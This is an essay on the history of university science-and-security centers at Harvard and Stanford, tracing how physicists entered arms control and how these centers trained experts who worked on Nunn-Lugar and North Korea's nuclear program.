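# University science-and-security centers and the training of technically literate arms control experts

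## Why physicists entered arms control

Science-and-security centers are university units where natural and social scientists study weapons and security policy together. The best-known ones took shape from the 1970s at Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and MIT, where physicists and political scientists worked together on nuclear weapons and taught younger people to do the same. Their main subject was arms control, meaning agreed or unilateral limits on weapons that are meant to make war less likely or less destructive. Disarmament aims instead to eliminate the weapons. Arms control became a field of its own toward the end of the 1950s, when American physicists and social scientists set out to stabilize the nuclear competition, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's summary of research by the historian Benjamin Wilson. By then physicists had been debating nuclear weapons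 for more than a decade.

### The weapons and the technical questions

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, it releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction that lasts about a millionth of a second. The materials that can sustain this reaction in a weapon, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, are called fissile materials, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction, so a country must either separate out the rare uranium-235 or irradiate uranium in a reactor and extract the plutonium that forms. It can deliver the weapon over a long distance with a ballistic missile, a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then coasts to its target, mostly above the atmosphere.

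A nuclear bomb does its damage with very little material. In *The Franck Report*, written in June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) estimated that a bomb of the coming decade might contain 20 kilograms of active material and split 6 percent of it, or 1.2 kilograms. They expected the explosion to equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city.

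Any agreement to limit nuclear weapons needs verification, which means checking, by technical or other means, that each party keeps to it. The Franck Report called for "actual and efficient controls" and outlined two schemes. Under the simpler one, international agents living at the mines would ration uranium ore, so that no nation had enough for large-scale separation. This would also rule out nuclear power. The more ambitious scheme would allow unlimited production but account for every pound of uranium. This would become harder once fissile material could be used to breed more from thorium, because inspectors would then have to track the thorium too. To stop nations from stockpiling bomb material, the report suggested diluting it with other isotopes, so that anyone who wanted a weapon would first need two or three years to develop a way of purifying it.

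A physicist or chemist can judge whether purification really takes two or three years. Whether that is enough warning for other governments to act on, and whether any government would let foreign agents live at its mines, are political questions. The proposal fails if either kind of answer is wrong. Missile defense also raises both technical and political questions. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson decided to deploy a system to intercept Soviet missiles. As the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer*, Johnson's science advisers had objected that the Soviet Union could easily defeat the system with countermeasures and would build more weapons in response. Whether they were right depends on both what a radar can distinguish and what the Soviet leadership would do.

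### Responsibility for the bomb

The usual explanation is that physicists entered arms control because they felt responsible for the bomb. The Franck Report is the best early evidence. James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, supervised plutonium chemistry at the University of Chicago for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build the bomb. He had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War, and his close friend, the physicist Niels Bohr, had been very critical of that work. According to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2021), a long interview with Franck's grandson, von Hippel, Franck joined the project in 1942 on the condition that he get a hearing at the highest level of government if the United States was in a position to use the bomb first.

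The Franck Report gave two reasons for scientists to advise the government on the atomic bomb. Earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, Franck and his colleagues wrote, but "We cannot take the same attitude now." They also knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware." The first reason applied only to the people who built the bomb, but the second applies to anyone who understands the weapon and can explain it. The report urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before representatives of the United Nations instead of using it on Japan without warning, which it predicted would lead to an arms race.

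A sense of responsibility did not settle what a scientist should recommend. The government asked four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the bomb, to consider a demonstration. They replied, as von Hippel quotes them, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Responsibility was also not the only thing on scientists' minds while they worked. The historian Sarah Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, cites the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who had secretly hoped the bomb would prove impossible and then became absorbed in making it. When Germany surrendered, Weisskopf recalled, "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind." Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, was the only one to leave the project on moral grounds.

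Bridger finds that this generation thought about ethics in individual terms, with each scientist asking what he had contributed and whether he should go on. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician whose work had made aerial bombing more efficient, wrote of "an acute attack of conscience" and moved away from fields with military uses, but most scientists did not. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, Edward Teller appealed to a duty to find out what nature allows, saying "I am afraid of ignorance." Hans Bethe, who opposed the weapon, said "I would have been happy if we had remained ignorant." After President Truman decided to go ahead, Bethe spent summers working on it at Los Alamos because, in von Hippel's account, he wanted to be on the inside.

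### Campaigns and conferences

Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945 and soon renamed it the Federation of American Scientists. Its *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*, written much later, describes the founders' creed as an "ethical obligation" on technically trained people to see that humankind benefits from their work. The founders also had a professional interest in their first campaign, because Congress was considering a bill that the younger scientists feared would put even academic nuclear research under military secrecy. They sent representatives to Washington, opened an office with volunteers within a month, and helped win a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. By 1948 the federation had nearly 2,500 members, according to its *Our History*. But its influence faded quickly, von Hippel writes, as the public lost interest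 and the scientists went back to research and teaching. The group declined further in the 1950s, when the FBI was watching advocates of arms control, and revived only in 1970.

The Pugwash conferences brought the argument to scientists on both sides of the Cold War. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists of all countries to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The first conference took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and Rotblat became the first secretary general. Pugwash working groups drew up technical bases for treaties. American and Soviet scientists also used the meetings, along with a smaller study group that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty helped to organize, to argue that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. It is hard to know how much these talks changed, but Mikhail Millionshchikov, the Soviet academician who ran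 the study group with Doty, credited them with helping to bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited both countries' missile defenses. He was not a neutral judge, though he was well placed to see what had influenced the Soviet side.

### Advising in secret

Physicists also entered arms control through the government. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower brought science advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its first chairman, James Killian of MIT, received "full access to all plans, programs, and activities involving science." Panels of mostly academic physicists reviewed missile programs and recommended canceling some. By the spring of 1958, one panel was warning that an attacker could surround a warhead with decoys. Bridger considers the committee's members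 arguably responsible for Eisenhower's support for a pause in nuclear testing and for talks on a test ban. Those talks led in 1963 to a treaty banning all tests except those underground. From outside the government, the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies had also pressed for a test ban, gathering the signatures of 11,000 scientists.

Prestige and access were clearly part of the attraction. Killian wrote with some pride that the committee stood "at the very summit of government." Money became an attraction with Jason, a group of academic physicists who, from 1959, advised the Pentagon part-time through a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. Members worked a day a week during the academic year and several weeks in summer, for roughly $200 a day. If they worked six weeks in summer, they would have earned about $13,000 a year, a large supplement to a professor's salary at the time.

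The Vietnam War is a rough test of how much these rewards mattered. In 1966 Jason members and a group of Harvard and MIT scientists designed a barrier of sensors to stop men and supplies from reaching South Vietnam. The Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, a former White House science adviser, hoped it would allow the bombing to wind down. Instead the armed forces used the sensors to direct air strikes in Laos and then in the ground war. Ten members who had attended Jason's 1967 summer session stayed away in 1968. The steering committee considered coincidence, competing meetings and low pay as explanations, and voted to raise the pay. The astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter still resigned in 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia, saying he was "simply unable to 'do business as usual.'" As many as nine members may have resigned in all. Pay therefore explains little about why members left, though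 it may partly explain why others stayed.

Access to policymakers was a stronger motive. George Rathjens, who headed a division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote to Kistiakowsky in 1966 that he felt like "an instrument for a policy with which I am very much in disagreement." He stayed on, hoping to have some influence, but wondered in the same letter whether this was "just a rationalization for doing the easy thing." Events in 1968 gave grounds for his doubt. When the science advisory committee reported that more bombing of North Vietnam would achieve little, Johnson remarked that bombing was not "a matter of science." Officials took up the committee's six technical suggestions, such as better guided bombs, but set aside its main conclusion.

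### Vietnam and a second generation

Bridger argues that the war shifted the ethical debate on campus from individuals to governments and institutions, including what kinds of research a university should accept and from whom. MIT was an obvious target because the federal government paid for almost 90 percent of its on-campus research. Students there wrote in a 1967 pamphlet that "Technology is not neutral, it is directed." Protests in 1969 gave rise to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and MIT eventually cut its ties to a laboratory that designed missile guidance.

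Von Hippel belonged to this second generation, and he has given two accounts of his conversion. In Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA’s Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years* (2025), he points to Franck's part in the wartime bomb project and recalls being "interested in nuclear-weapons policy growing up." In the earlier, longer interview, he says that Franck never talked about the project, that the family did not discuss politics with the children, and that as a young researcher in Chicago he was "completely oblivious" to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He credits the antiwar students at Stanford, where he was an assistant professor of physics from 1966, as the decisive influence. This account is probably the better guide, since it passes over the more appealing story of family influence. The Arms Control Association's *April 2025 Books of Note* (2025), in its notice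 of von Hippel's memoir, similarly traces his love of physics to Franck and his views on nuclear weapons to the Vietnam protests.

Von Hippel also wanted a more useful career. After about ten years in physics, his results seemed meager for the effort, and he "concluded that elementary-particle theory would progress as well without me." He left the field by choice, after looking at openings at two universities. Wanting more useful work does not rule out a sense of responsibility, but because he was seven years old when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, it would have to be the second kind in the Franck Report, which comes from understanding the weapon.

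### What neither route supplied

In 1969 Stanford graduate student Joel Primack asked the physicist Sidney Drell, who advised President Nixon, why the policy was "so stupid" if the advice was good. Drell could not say, because the advice was secret. Primack and von Hippel looked for advisory reports that had later become public, and concluded that officials sometimes used advisory committees to lend authority to decisions they had already made for political reasons. Officials could ignore a secret report without consequence, and outside critics could not cite or check it.

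The fight over missile defense showed that open technical argument could influence Congress. Bethe and Richard Garwin published the case against the system in Scientific American in 1968. Suburban residents were already protesting against nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, so Congress had reason to listen, and in 1969 the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate to save the funding. But Bethe and Garwin had advised the government for years, and a younger physicist without a security clearance had few places to learn such analysis. In 1973 Nixon, angry at advisers who had contradicted the White House in public, abolished the science advisory committee.

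Some training existed, but it prepared people to work inside the defense establishment. A summer seminar at UCLA recruited young scientists as military advisers, and Jason talked of bringing in "junior Jasons." Outside the establishment, groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists had begun to take technical analyses to the press, sometimes with staff fresh from their doctorates, but these groups did not train students or grant degrees.

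Von Hippel's position in the early 1970s shows how little room there was in between. His study with Primack sat in a closet at Stanford until a journalist asked about student workshops. By then von Hippel was at Argonne National Laboratory, which depended on money from the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1971 he and Primack published an article that criticized the commission, among others. A senior commission official telephoned the laboratory to complain, and von Hippel's division director asked him, "Frank, are you planning on writing any more articles like this?" Two years later the Ford Foundation began paying universities to host such work.

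## Harvard and the Ford Foundation's plan for a new generation of experts

The Ford Foundation's early grants for arms control went to people who were already experts. It had supported Paul Doty's study group of American and Soviet scientists since 1963, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, and in the early 1960s it had paid for a group of Harvard and MIT faculty to study the subject. In the early 1970s, Doty and the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, decided that Ford should pay to train new experts.

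### The succession problem

Doty had worked on the Manhattan Project as a young biochemist and later advised Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Nixon. Bundy had been a dean at Harvard and then Kennedy's national security adviser, and had played a key part in expanding the war in Vietnam. He was not an obvious patron for this work. During the Kennedy administration, he had opposed the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for informal contacts between American and Soviet scientists.

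Steven Miller, who came to the Harvard center as a fellow in 1977 and stayed, later reconstructed its origins from documents and reminiscences. He cautions that some of the reminiscences may be wrong. By his account, Doty and Bundy both feared that the wartime generation of arms control experts would have no successors. The fear was reasonable, because many of the older experts had learned the subject by building the bomb or serving on secret panels, and younger scientists still had few paid positions that let them study it openly.

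According to Harvard lore, Doty and Bundy came up with the university centers over a pitcher of martinis at a summer arms control meeting in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched the plan on a napkin. Miller repeats the story but does not vouch for it. He is more confident that Bundy made the program a personal priority and avoided the foundation's normal procedures. Ford approached a few universities on its own initiative, and Doty did not need to spend much time on proposals.

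The trustees still had a say. Carl Kaysen, a former government adviser who wrote Bundy's obituary for the American Philosophical Society, recalled that Bundy convened a panel of consultants and that the board acted on its report in March 1973. *Europe and the United States in a changing world* (1973), a Ford Foundation staff paper for that month's meeting, also covered the foundation's role in arms control. Choosing the universities without an open competition saved time, but it also let Bundy, a former Harvard dean, give Harvard the largest grant.

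### The grants

The Ford Foundation's board appropriated $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Harvard received $3 million of this, and Cornell received $400,000 for five years. According to Ford's annual report, the purpose was to train scholars and scientists who could offer expert guidance, along with "replenishment of the intellectual capital" of the field.

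Sources differ on who else was in the first round. Ford's annual report for the year to September 1973 lists Harvard, Cornell, MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva. Kaysen, writing 25 years later, named Stanford and left out Geneva. The annual report is probably right, because Ford wrote it at the time and Stanford's grant seems to have started later. Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* covers the year from March 1976, so if Stanford reported once a year, its grant began around March 1974. The chemist Franklin Long had already founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program in 1970, although Kaysen remembered the grants as creating new centers.

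Sources disagree on when the Harvard center was founded. The Harvard Gazette's *Paul Doty, 91, founder of Belfer Center* (2011) gives 1974, while *Inside Kennedy School's long fight*, Harvard Kennedy School's history of its nuclear work, gives 1973. The center began as a program within Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and became a center later. In May 1977 The Harvard Crimson reported that the Ford Foundation would give $4 million to create a Center for Science and International Affairs at the Kennedy School of Government, with Doty as its head. The center took its present name, the Belfer Center, after the Belfer family endowed it again in 1997.

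The 1977 grant mattered more than its size suggests, because most of it was a permanent endowment or went to expanding the existing program. Until then the program had relied on smaller annual grants from Ford, according to Kendall's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, a Crimson article published two days after the first report. Academics call this soft money, meaning that salaries depend on temporary grants, with no permanent commitment from the university. Ira Jackson, an associate dean, told Kendall that the center would no longer need soft money or have to do "job shop" studies for the government. This was optimistic, because even if the whole $4 million had gone into an endowment paying out 5 percent a year, it would have yielded $200,000 annually, enough for a small permanent staff but not for all the fellows and their research.

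Ford tried the same approach at Cornell on a smaller scale. In 1978 it offered $500,000 toward an endowment and required Cornell to contribute $250,000 and provide further annual support. Cornell never provided the annual support.

### How the center trained people

The center trained people mainly by funding graduate students and recent PhDs to spend time in residence at Harvard, where they researched security policy among others working on the same questions. It had 11 of these fellows in 1973–74 and 21 the following year, when it had a directing staff of four under Doty.

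Fellows met outside experts and officials at seminars. Miller and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist, still host weekly seminars where graduate students and fellows can question leading policy experts in private. Doty also founded a quarterly journal, International Security, where the center's members could publish, and was its first editor-in-chief. Miller later took it over and, by the school's account, made it the most-cited journal in its field.

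Younger researchers worked on shared projects with people who had held office. In the 1980s the political scientists Joseph Nye and Graham Allison and the nuclear specialist Albert Carnesale ran a project on how a nuclear war might start and how leaders could avoid it. They held conferences and edited a book, *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985). Nye had been in charge of nonproliferation policy under President Carter, and had often consulted Doty and Carnesale while in government. He told Harvard Kennedy School that the clearest way to carry an idea into a government was "inside a skull," and he thought the project's most important product was probably the younger scholars who later took government posts.

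More than 400 research fellows passed through the center in about 25 years, or about 16 a year. The school now claims that its security programs have trained more than 1,700 practitioners and scholars since 1973, a broader category. Both figures include political scientists and others with no scientific training, so they overstate how many hybrid experts the center produced, meaning people who can do original technical analysis and apply it to a policy decision.

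### The Soviet arsenal in 1991

The center's best-known work is a study of what would happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. In 1991 the country had more than 27,000 of them. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* counts several thousand in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, republics that were about to become independent.

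*Reducing the nuclear dangers from the former Soviet Union*, a paper from the period, describes three risks. The republics might divide the arsenal among themselves, leaving some weapons with governments that could not guard them. If the custody system broke down during the transition, people might steal, seize, sell or use a weapon. Fissile material, components and know-how might also leak abroad, even if the finished weapons stayed where they were. To judge these risks, an analyst had to know how the Soviet military stored and controlled its warheads and whether a republic such as Ukraine would claim those on its soil.

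The center's director, the physicist Ashton Carter, led a Harvard team that worked on the problem that summer and autumn. This was part of a joint project with Stanford and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, paid for much of it. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) described the Soviet weapons complex and its command and control system, and how that system could fail under revolution, secession or civil disorder. It recommended that the United States pay to help secure the weapons. In this new form of arms control, two former opponents would act together against a common danger instead of limiting each other's forces.

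Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had been trying to do something similar. He met the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, after a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, and came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under control. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed a package that combined nuclear assistance with humanitarian aid. Polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, and the White House gave the proposal little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in mid-November.

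Six days later, on November 19, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and his colleagues from Stanford and Brookings together with Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. Carter presented the study, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. On November 21 he repeated the briefing for 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the Nunn-Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8 on November 25, and President Bush signed it on December 12. The law committed $400 million to securing and dismantling Soviet weapons.

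### How much the study mattered

Harvard Kennedy School's claim that Carter saw the danger "well before others did" is hard to sustain. Nunn had been worried since August at the latest. By September 13 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had published Spring's *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?* (1991), which complained that Western leaders were using fears about the weapons to justify propping up a central Soviet authority. The school also writes that the report "proved decisive," but Carter's own account is more modest. In a book he wrote with William Perry, who had led the Stanford team, he recalled that the senators and their aides were already "working on a similar scheme" when he briefed them.

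The second claim is better supported. Several senators who had opposed the first proposal supported the second within about two weeks, and Nunn and Lugar called this the most abrupt change of Senate opinion they had seen. They credited Carter's analysis with persuading colleagues that the danger outweighed voters' hostility to aid. But the briefing wasn't the only change. Nunn now had a Republican partner, and the new bill put more weight on weapons and less on aid. Carter and Perry also mention some bargaining at the breakfast, which Nunn made Carter swear to keep secret.

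Four Soviet specialists, from inside and outside the government, also came to Washington that autumn to ask for help in storing and dismantling warheads. Sara Kutchesfahani, who interviewed participants for a 2010 dissertation at University College London, found that these visitors did more than anyone else to convey a sense of crisis to the key senators. In her account, the Harvard study then gave the senators the knowledge they needed to argue for a program. A case study from the National Defense University similarly concludes that the Harvard study provided analysis to support what Nunn had been saying for months.

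*Nunn-Lugar Report*, by the historian Soskis (2013) for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the most direct attempt to work out what would have happened without the study. Soskis thought Nunn might have passed a similar bill anyway, but almost certainly not as quickly. He could not establish how much of the Harvard proposal ended up in the law. His evidence was also not fully independent, because it came largely from participants and from foundations with an interest in the answer. Still, his conclusion seems about right given the dates. The Soviet Union dissolved in late December, and even a few months' delay would have left the new states without American help when control of the weapons was most uncertain.

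One would also expect a standing center to work quickly. Carter's team finished its study about three months after the coup, which would have been difficult if he had first needed to find money and recruit people. Ford had helped build the institution where Carter worked, but Carnegie also deserves some of the credit. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, an essay about the people behind the program, describes how Hamburg and his colleague Jane Wales had spent the years since 1982 bringing American experts together with Soviet scientists and members of Congress. By 1991 Carter, Perry, Nunn and Lugar already knew one another through Carnegie's meetings, which had helped give Carter an audience for his work.

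By 2009, the Nunn-Lugar program had helped to dismantle or eliminate 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines, according to totals that Soskis collected. The Cato Institute's *The Nunn-Lugar Act*, an early critique, objected that the program had achieved relatively little and was paying for things like housing for former Soviet officers. The later totals largely answer the first objection, although Russia would presumably have scrapped some of these weapons without American money.

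A more dramatic measure of success is less reliable. Allison's *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?* begins with a remark made in December 1991 by Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense. If the Soviets had 25,000 weapons and kept control of 99 percent, Cheney said, as many as 250 could still get away. Cheney was only calculating 1 percent of the arsenal, but the National Security Archive treats his remark as a prediction and gives Nunn-Lugar much of the credit for the fact that no weapons got away. The difference between 250 and zero does not show how many weapons the program kept from being lost.

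Members of the study team also carried out its proposal. Carter, later secretary of defense, oversaw the program at the Pentagon from 1993. Laura Holgate, whom the U.S. Department of Defense describes as his assistant at Harvard, joined the effort the same year and eventually became the deputy assistant secretary responsible for it.

### Managing the Atom

Harvard's next large nuclear project focused on fissile material, much of which sat in poorly guarded buildings in many countries. John Holdren, a theoretical physicist, came to the Kennedy School in 1996. He persuaded Bunn, then on the White House science staff, to join him. The two had worked together on a classified government study of how to secure Soviet weapons and materials. At Harvard they started the Project on Managing the Atom, which follows Doty's pattern of fellows, seminars and a small research staff. Hui Zhang, a physicist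 first trained in China, has been at the project since 1999, studying China's weapons program and the security of its nuclear facilities.

Bunn wrote a series of reports, *Securing the Bomb*, on how terrorists might obtain material for a crude weapon. Officials paid much more attention to this danger after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States set up the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, through which governments secured or removed more than four tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Many countries also converted medical and other civilian facilities to low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb. The United States spent as much as $500 million a year on this work. Harvard Kennedy School says that Bunn conceived the initiative and suggested the four-year effort to secure vulnerable material that world leaders approved at a summit in 2010. The school is describing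 its own professor, however, and the 2001 attacks would probably have led to a similar program anyway.

The project has depended heavily on outside grants, which the 1977 endowment was supposed to make unnecessary. The MacArthur Foundation gave about $20.4 million between 1987 and 2021, a total that must include support for earlier work at the center, since the project began in 1996. In 2022 MacArthur also funded a research network there to reconsider nuclear deterrence, and more than 80 scholars from 15 institutions joined.

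Bunn's own claims about influence are fairly cautious. He believes that China adopted at least two major rules on nuclear security after his team held workshops explaining why they were needed. The timing is consistent with this, but China might have adopted the rules anyway. There is better evidence that the fellowships helped the project get its ideas heard in Beijing. In a 2024 talk there, Bunn argued that restraint in building nuclear weapons was in China's own interest. Fan Jishe, a former Managing the Atom fellow and a senior scholar at the Communist Party's central school, heard the talk and asked him to write it up for a journal that Fan helps to edit.

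## How Stanford paired physicists with political scientists

Doty ran the Harvard center alone, but when Stanford founded its own center in May 1983, it appointed two directors, one from the natural sciences and one from the social sciences. The first two were Sidney Drell, the physicist whom Primack had questioned in 1969 about his secret advice to Nixon, and John Lewis, a political scientist who studied China. They named it the Center for International Security and Arms Control. It became the Center for International Security and Cooperation in 1998 and is usually known as CISAC.

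The center grew out of an undergraduate course that Lewis, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the law professor John Barton started in 1970. According to CISAC's short history, the Ford Foundation paid for the course and a textbook in 1973, which may be why Kaysen remembered Stanford as part of the first round. Ford added a five-year grant for training and research in 1974 and endowment money in 1978. Stanford finished matching the endowment in 1983, and the center then opened.

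### Recruiting the directors

Stanford has kept the two-director rule ever since. Drell's successors as science director included William Perry, who had run a company and served in Carter's Pentagon; Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory; and Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

CISAC (2009) published a transcript of its 25th-anniversary party, at which several people explained how they had come to the center. When Perry was preparing to lead the first American military delegation to China, he found that nobody in the Defense Department knew anything about modern China. A State Department official sent him to Lewis, who spent an evening briefing him. After Perry left the government, he stopped by to thank Lewis, who walked him down the hall and said, "This is your office." Some years later Perry telephoned May, who had retired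 from Livermore, and suggested that he do his work at Stanford.

This gave the center first-rate technical judgment for little money, but it could not solve the succession problem that had worried Doty and Bundy. These people had learned about weapons in laboratories and the Pentagon and came to Stanford late in their careers, so the center needed another way to find younger scientists.

### The science fellows

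In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation gave the center a grant to bring in mid-career scientists. Three years into the program, Spangenburg explained in *How to Study Arms Control* that before it began, scientists had few chances in mid-career to learn the technical and political issues behind the arms control debate. Drell said that he wanted to "restock the talent pool" with scientists who could act as critics or consultants, like the outside critics and inside advisers of the 1960s.

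Benoit Morel, one of the early fellows, was a 38-year-old French-Swiss theorist of elementary particles, the field von Hippel had left in the 1970s. He took the fellowship while he considered his future, and afterward chose not to return to Europe and his theoretical research. Spangenburg said about half the science fellows made this sort of career shift. The other half presumably returned to science, which was acceptable by Drell's standard, since a working physicist can also be a consultant.

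Sally Ride, a physicist and the first American woman in space, left NASA in 1987 to become a fellow at the center. Theodore Postol had come from the Pentagon and helped build the program. Much of the center's technical work then was on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a defense against Soviet missiles. When supporters argued that hitting a missile was as easy as shooting at the moon, Drell replied that "the moon doesn't shoot back," meaning that a defense has to work against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. Gloria Duffy, a fellow in the early 1980s who later worked at the Pentagon, said at the anniversary party that the center's research became the basis for canceling the initiative. She probably gave the research too much credit, because the Soviet Union had already collapsed when the Clinton administration ended the initiative.

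The fellowship seems to have had little formal structure. Arseny Berezin, a physicist from Leningrad, arrived in September 1989. In his memoirs, which the historian David Holloway read aloud at the party, his hosts gave him an office, a computer and a typewriter, taught him to use the coffee machine, and left him to himself. He took a pile of journals from the library and started reading. After a week Lewis called him in to ask why he looked so gloomy. (Lewis interrupted the reading to call Berezin a good fiction writer, so some of this may be embellished.)

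Other accounts are warmer but similar. Lynn Eden, who later helped run the center, first visited while a fellow at what is now Harvard's Belfer Center, where she had mixed only with other fellows. At Stanford, Postol rounded up an eminent professor of medicine and another colleague and took them all to lunch. A physicist could learn a lot about politics at such lunches, but how much depended on who happened to be around.

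Scientists who gave up a laboratory or a research field for a fellowship also needed a job afterward. Duffy recalled that Drell "went to bat" to win regular faculty appointments for Ride, Postol and Coit Blacker, a specialist on the Soviet Union. Both scientists had left by the end of 1989, Ride for the University of California, San Diego, and Postol for MIT, where he later disputed the Army's claims for its Patriot missile. Blacker was still teaching at Stanford in 2009, but three cases are too few to show whether scientists were harder to keep.

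### A plutonium expert in North Korea

Hecker's visits to North Korea are the best example of what the pairing could do, although he did not yet work at Stanford when they began. Lewis had been talking to North Korean officials since the late 1980s. In 2003 they indicated they might let him into the Yongbyon nuclear center, and he asked Hecker, then at Los Alamos, to come as the scientific expert. North Korea had expelled international inspectors the previous December. It said it had since reprocessed 8,000 spent fuel rods, dissolving them to extract the plutonium, and seemed to worry that Washington did not believe it.

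The group spent January 8, 2004, at Yongbyon. Two weeks later, in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) told a Senate committee that the control room displays and a plume of steam confirmed that a small reactor was running. It would be making about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, but he could not tell how well it had run over the past year. His hosts said that a larger reactor had been within a year of completion when work stopped in 1994. Hecker saw cracked concrete and corroded steel, and judged that it was now much further from completion.

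At the storage pool, many of the canisters that had held the fuel rods were open or missing, but some were still closed. When Hecker pointed this out, the technicians let him pick a closed one at random and opened it under water, and it was empty. He concluded that the rods were gone, though he could not rule out that North Korea had moved them to another storage site, at serious risk to its workers.

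The reprocessing plant's staff answered his questions about the chemistry competently. They said they had processed 375 kilograms of uranium a day. At that rate, 50 tonnes of fuel would take about 133 days, which fits the five-and-a-half-month campaign they described. But the plant was idle when he saw it, and he could not tell whether it had run in early 2003.

Then Hecker's hosts showed him a glass jar that they said held 200 grams of plutonium metal. Plutonium is very dense and gives off heat, and the jar felt reasonably heavy and slightly warm in his gloved hand, though everything else in the building was cold. A radiation detector registered a count. All of this was consistent with plutonium, but he told the senators that he could not definitively identify the metal. To tell when North Korea made it, he would also have had to measure how much of one plutonium isotope had decayed into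 americium.

North Korean officials asked whether he was convinced that they had a nuclear "deterrent." He replied that a deterrent required the ability to make plutonium metal, build a working device from it, and fit the device to a missile or another delivery system. He had seen evidence only of the first. The officials had hoped for a more definite answer, but they also worried that Washington would use his conclusions as a pretext for an attack. A visitor who knew less about weapons might easily have reported that North Korea had shown him a nuclear weapon.

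Hecker knew much less about Korea. *Hinge Points*, his later book with Serbin on the North Korean program, describes him as starting with "pretty much a blank slate." Lewis had the contacts that got the group into North Korea. Jack Pritchard, who had recently been the State Department's chief negotiator with North Korea, knew what each side had said in earlier talks. From 2006 the group also included Robert Carlin, who had first studied the country as a CIA analyst in 1974 and could tell which of its official statements mattered. Hecker calls them "indispensable tutors on politics and diplomacy."

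In 2004 Pritchard also raised American intelligence agencies' belief that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, which would give it a second route to a bomb. Hecker had no way to check this at Yongbyon. The vice foreign minister said his country had no such program, and no equipment or scientists for one.

In November 2010 the North Koreans showed that this was no longer true, if it ever had been. Hecker, by then co-director of the Stanford center, went back to Yongbyon with Lewis and Carlin. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes looking down from an observation deck at what his guides said were 2,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. He had expected a few small groups of them. The building had been a fuel rod plant when he visited it in 2008, and nobody outside North Korea had noticed the change.

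The guides hurried the visitors along and volunteered little. But Hecker kept asking, and the chief process engineer eventually told him what he most wanted to know, the plant's enrichment capacity. From this he estimated that the plant could produce up to 2 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year for reactor fuel or, if the engineers rearranged the centrifuges, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for weapons. He could not confirm that the plant was fully operational.

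Hecker's hosts said they had begun building the plant in April 2009 and finished it a few days before he came. In his trip report, dated November 20, he was surprised but allowed that they might have done so. Less than three weeks later, in *What I Found in North Korea*, Hecker (2010) called the schedule "not credible," because North Korea would have needed special alloys and parts that it probably could not make, and because groups of centrifuges take a long time to get running smoothly. He thought engineers had most likely got the machines working somewhere else and then moved them. He also now considered it "highly likely" that a hidden plant capable of making bomb material existed elsewhere, which he had described in the trip report only as his greatest concern.

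A useful agreement would now have to cover more than Yongbyon, since closing it might leave a hidden plant running. Hecker also expected the uranium program to be harder to negotiate away than the plutonium program, because North Korea could plausibly say it needed the fuel for a power reactor. He proposed asking North Korea for no more bombs, no better bombs and no exports. In return, the United States would address North Korea's insecurity along the lines of a joint statement the two governments had made in 2000. He and Carlin took their findings to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on November 23, according to *2010*, a web page about the trip by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

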